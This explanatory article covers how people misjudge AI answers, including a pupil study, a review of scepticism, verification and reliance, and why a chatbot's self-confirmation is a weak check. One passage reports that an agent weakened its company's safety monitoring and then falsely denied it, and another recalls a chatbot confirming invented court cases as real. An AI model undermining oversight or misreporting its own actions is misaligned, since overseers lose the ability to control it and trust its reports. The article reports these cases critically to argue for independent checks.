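The pupils were poor at recognising when they needed to ask a follow-up question. They rated 71.4% of the answers that researchers considered vague or superficial as at least partly useful, compared with 75.9% of the good ones. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was 0.07, no better than chance. Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging answers, as were those who said they already knew more about the topic. On average, the pupils explained about half of the problems correctly.

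The researchers judged whether answers were deep enough to help someone understand the science, so the result is more about poor explanations than false statements. The model was also old. A newer one would probably give fewer vague answers, but that wouldn't help pupils recognise the rest.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to advice from AI systems such as customer-service chatbots. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, because someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies examined reliance, but by the review's classification only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when an intervention reduces reliance on wrong answers, researchers often can't tell whether people checked more or just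 became more sceptical.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, as did sources, which make answers easier to check.

### Asking the model and checking a source

When a user asks a chatbot to confirm its own answer, the fault that produced a wrong answer can also produce a wrong confirmation. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 facts wrong and repeats eight of those errors when asked to confirm them. Asking would expose only two errors. Checking the same facts in a reference book that is wrong about one fact in 20, for unrelated reasons, would expose nine or ten. An imperfect source can therefore be a useful check if its mistakes differ from the chatbot's. A second chatbot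 that learned from much of the same text is a weaker check than it seems.

The New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court cases were real relied on its confirmation that they were. Asking an AI agent what it has done carries a similar risk. ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A log that the agent can't edit would be better evidence than its answer.

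Questioning the model is still a good way to find out where to look. It can name the relevant clause, link to a source, show a calculation or split a broad claim into facts that are easier to look up. These answers help only if the user then checks them outside the conversation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A customer who found the right page could have discovered the error, whatever the chatbot would have said if asked "Are you sure?"
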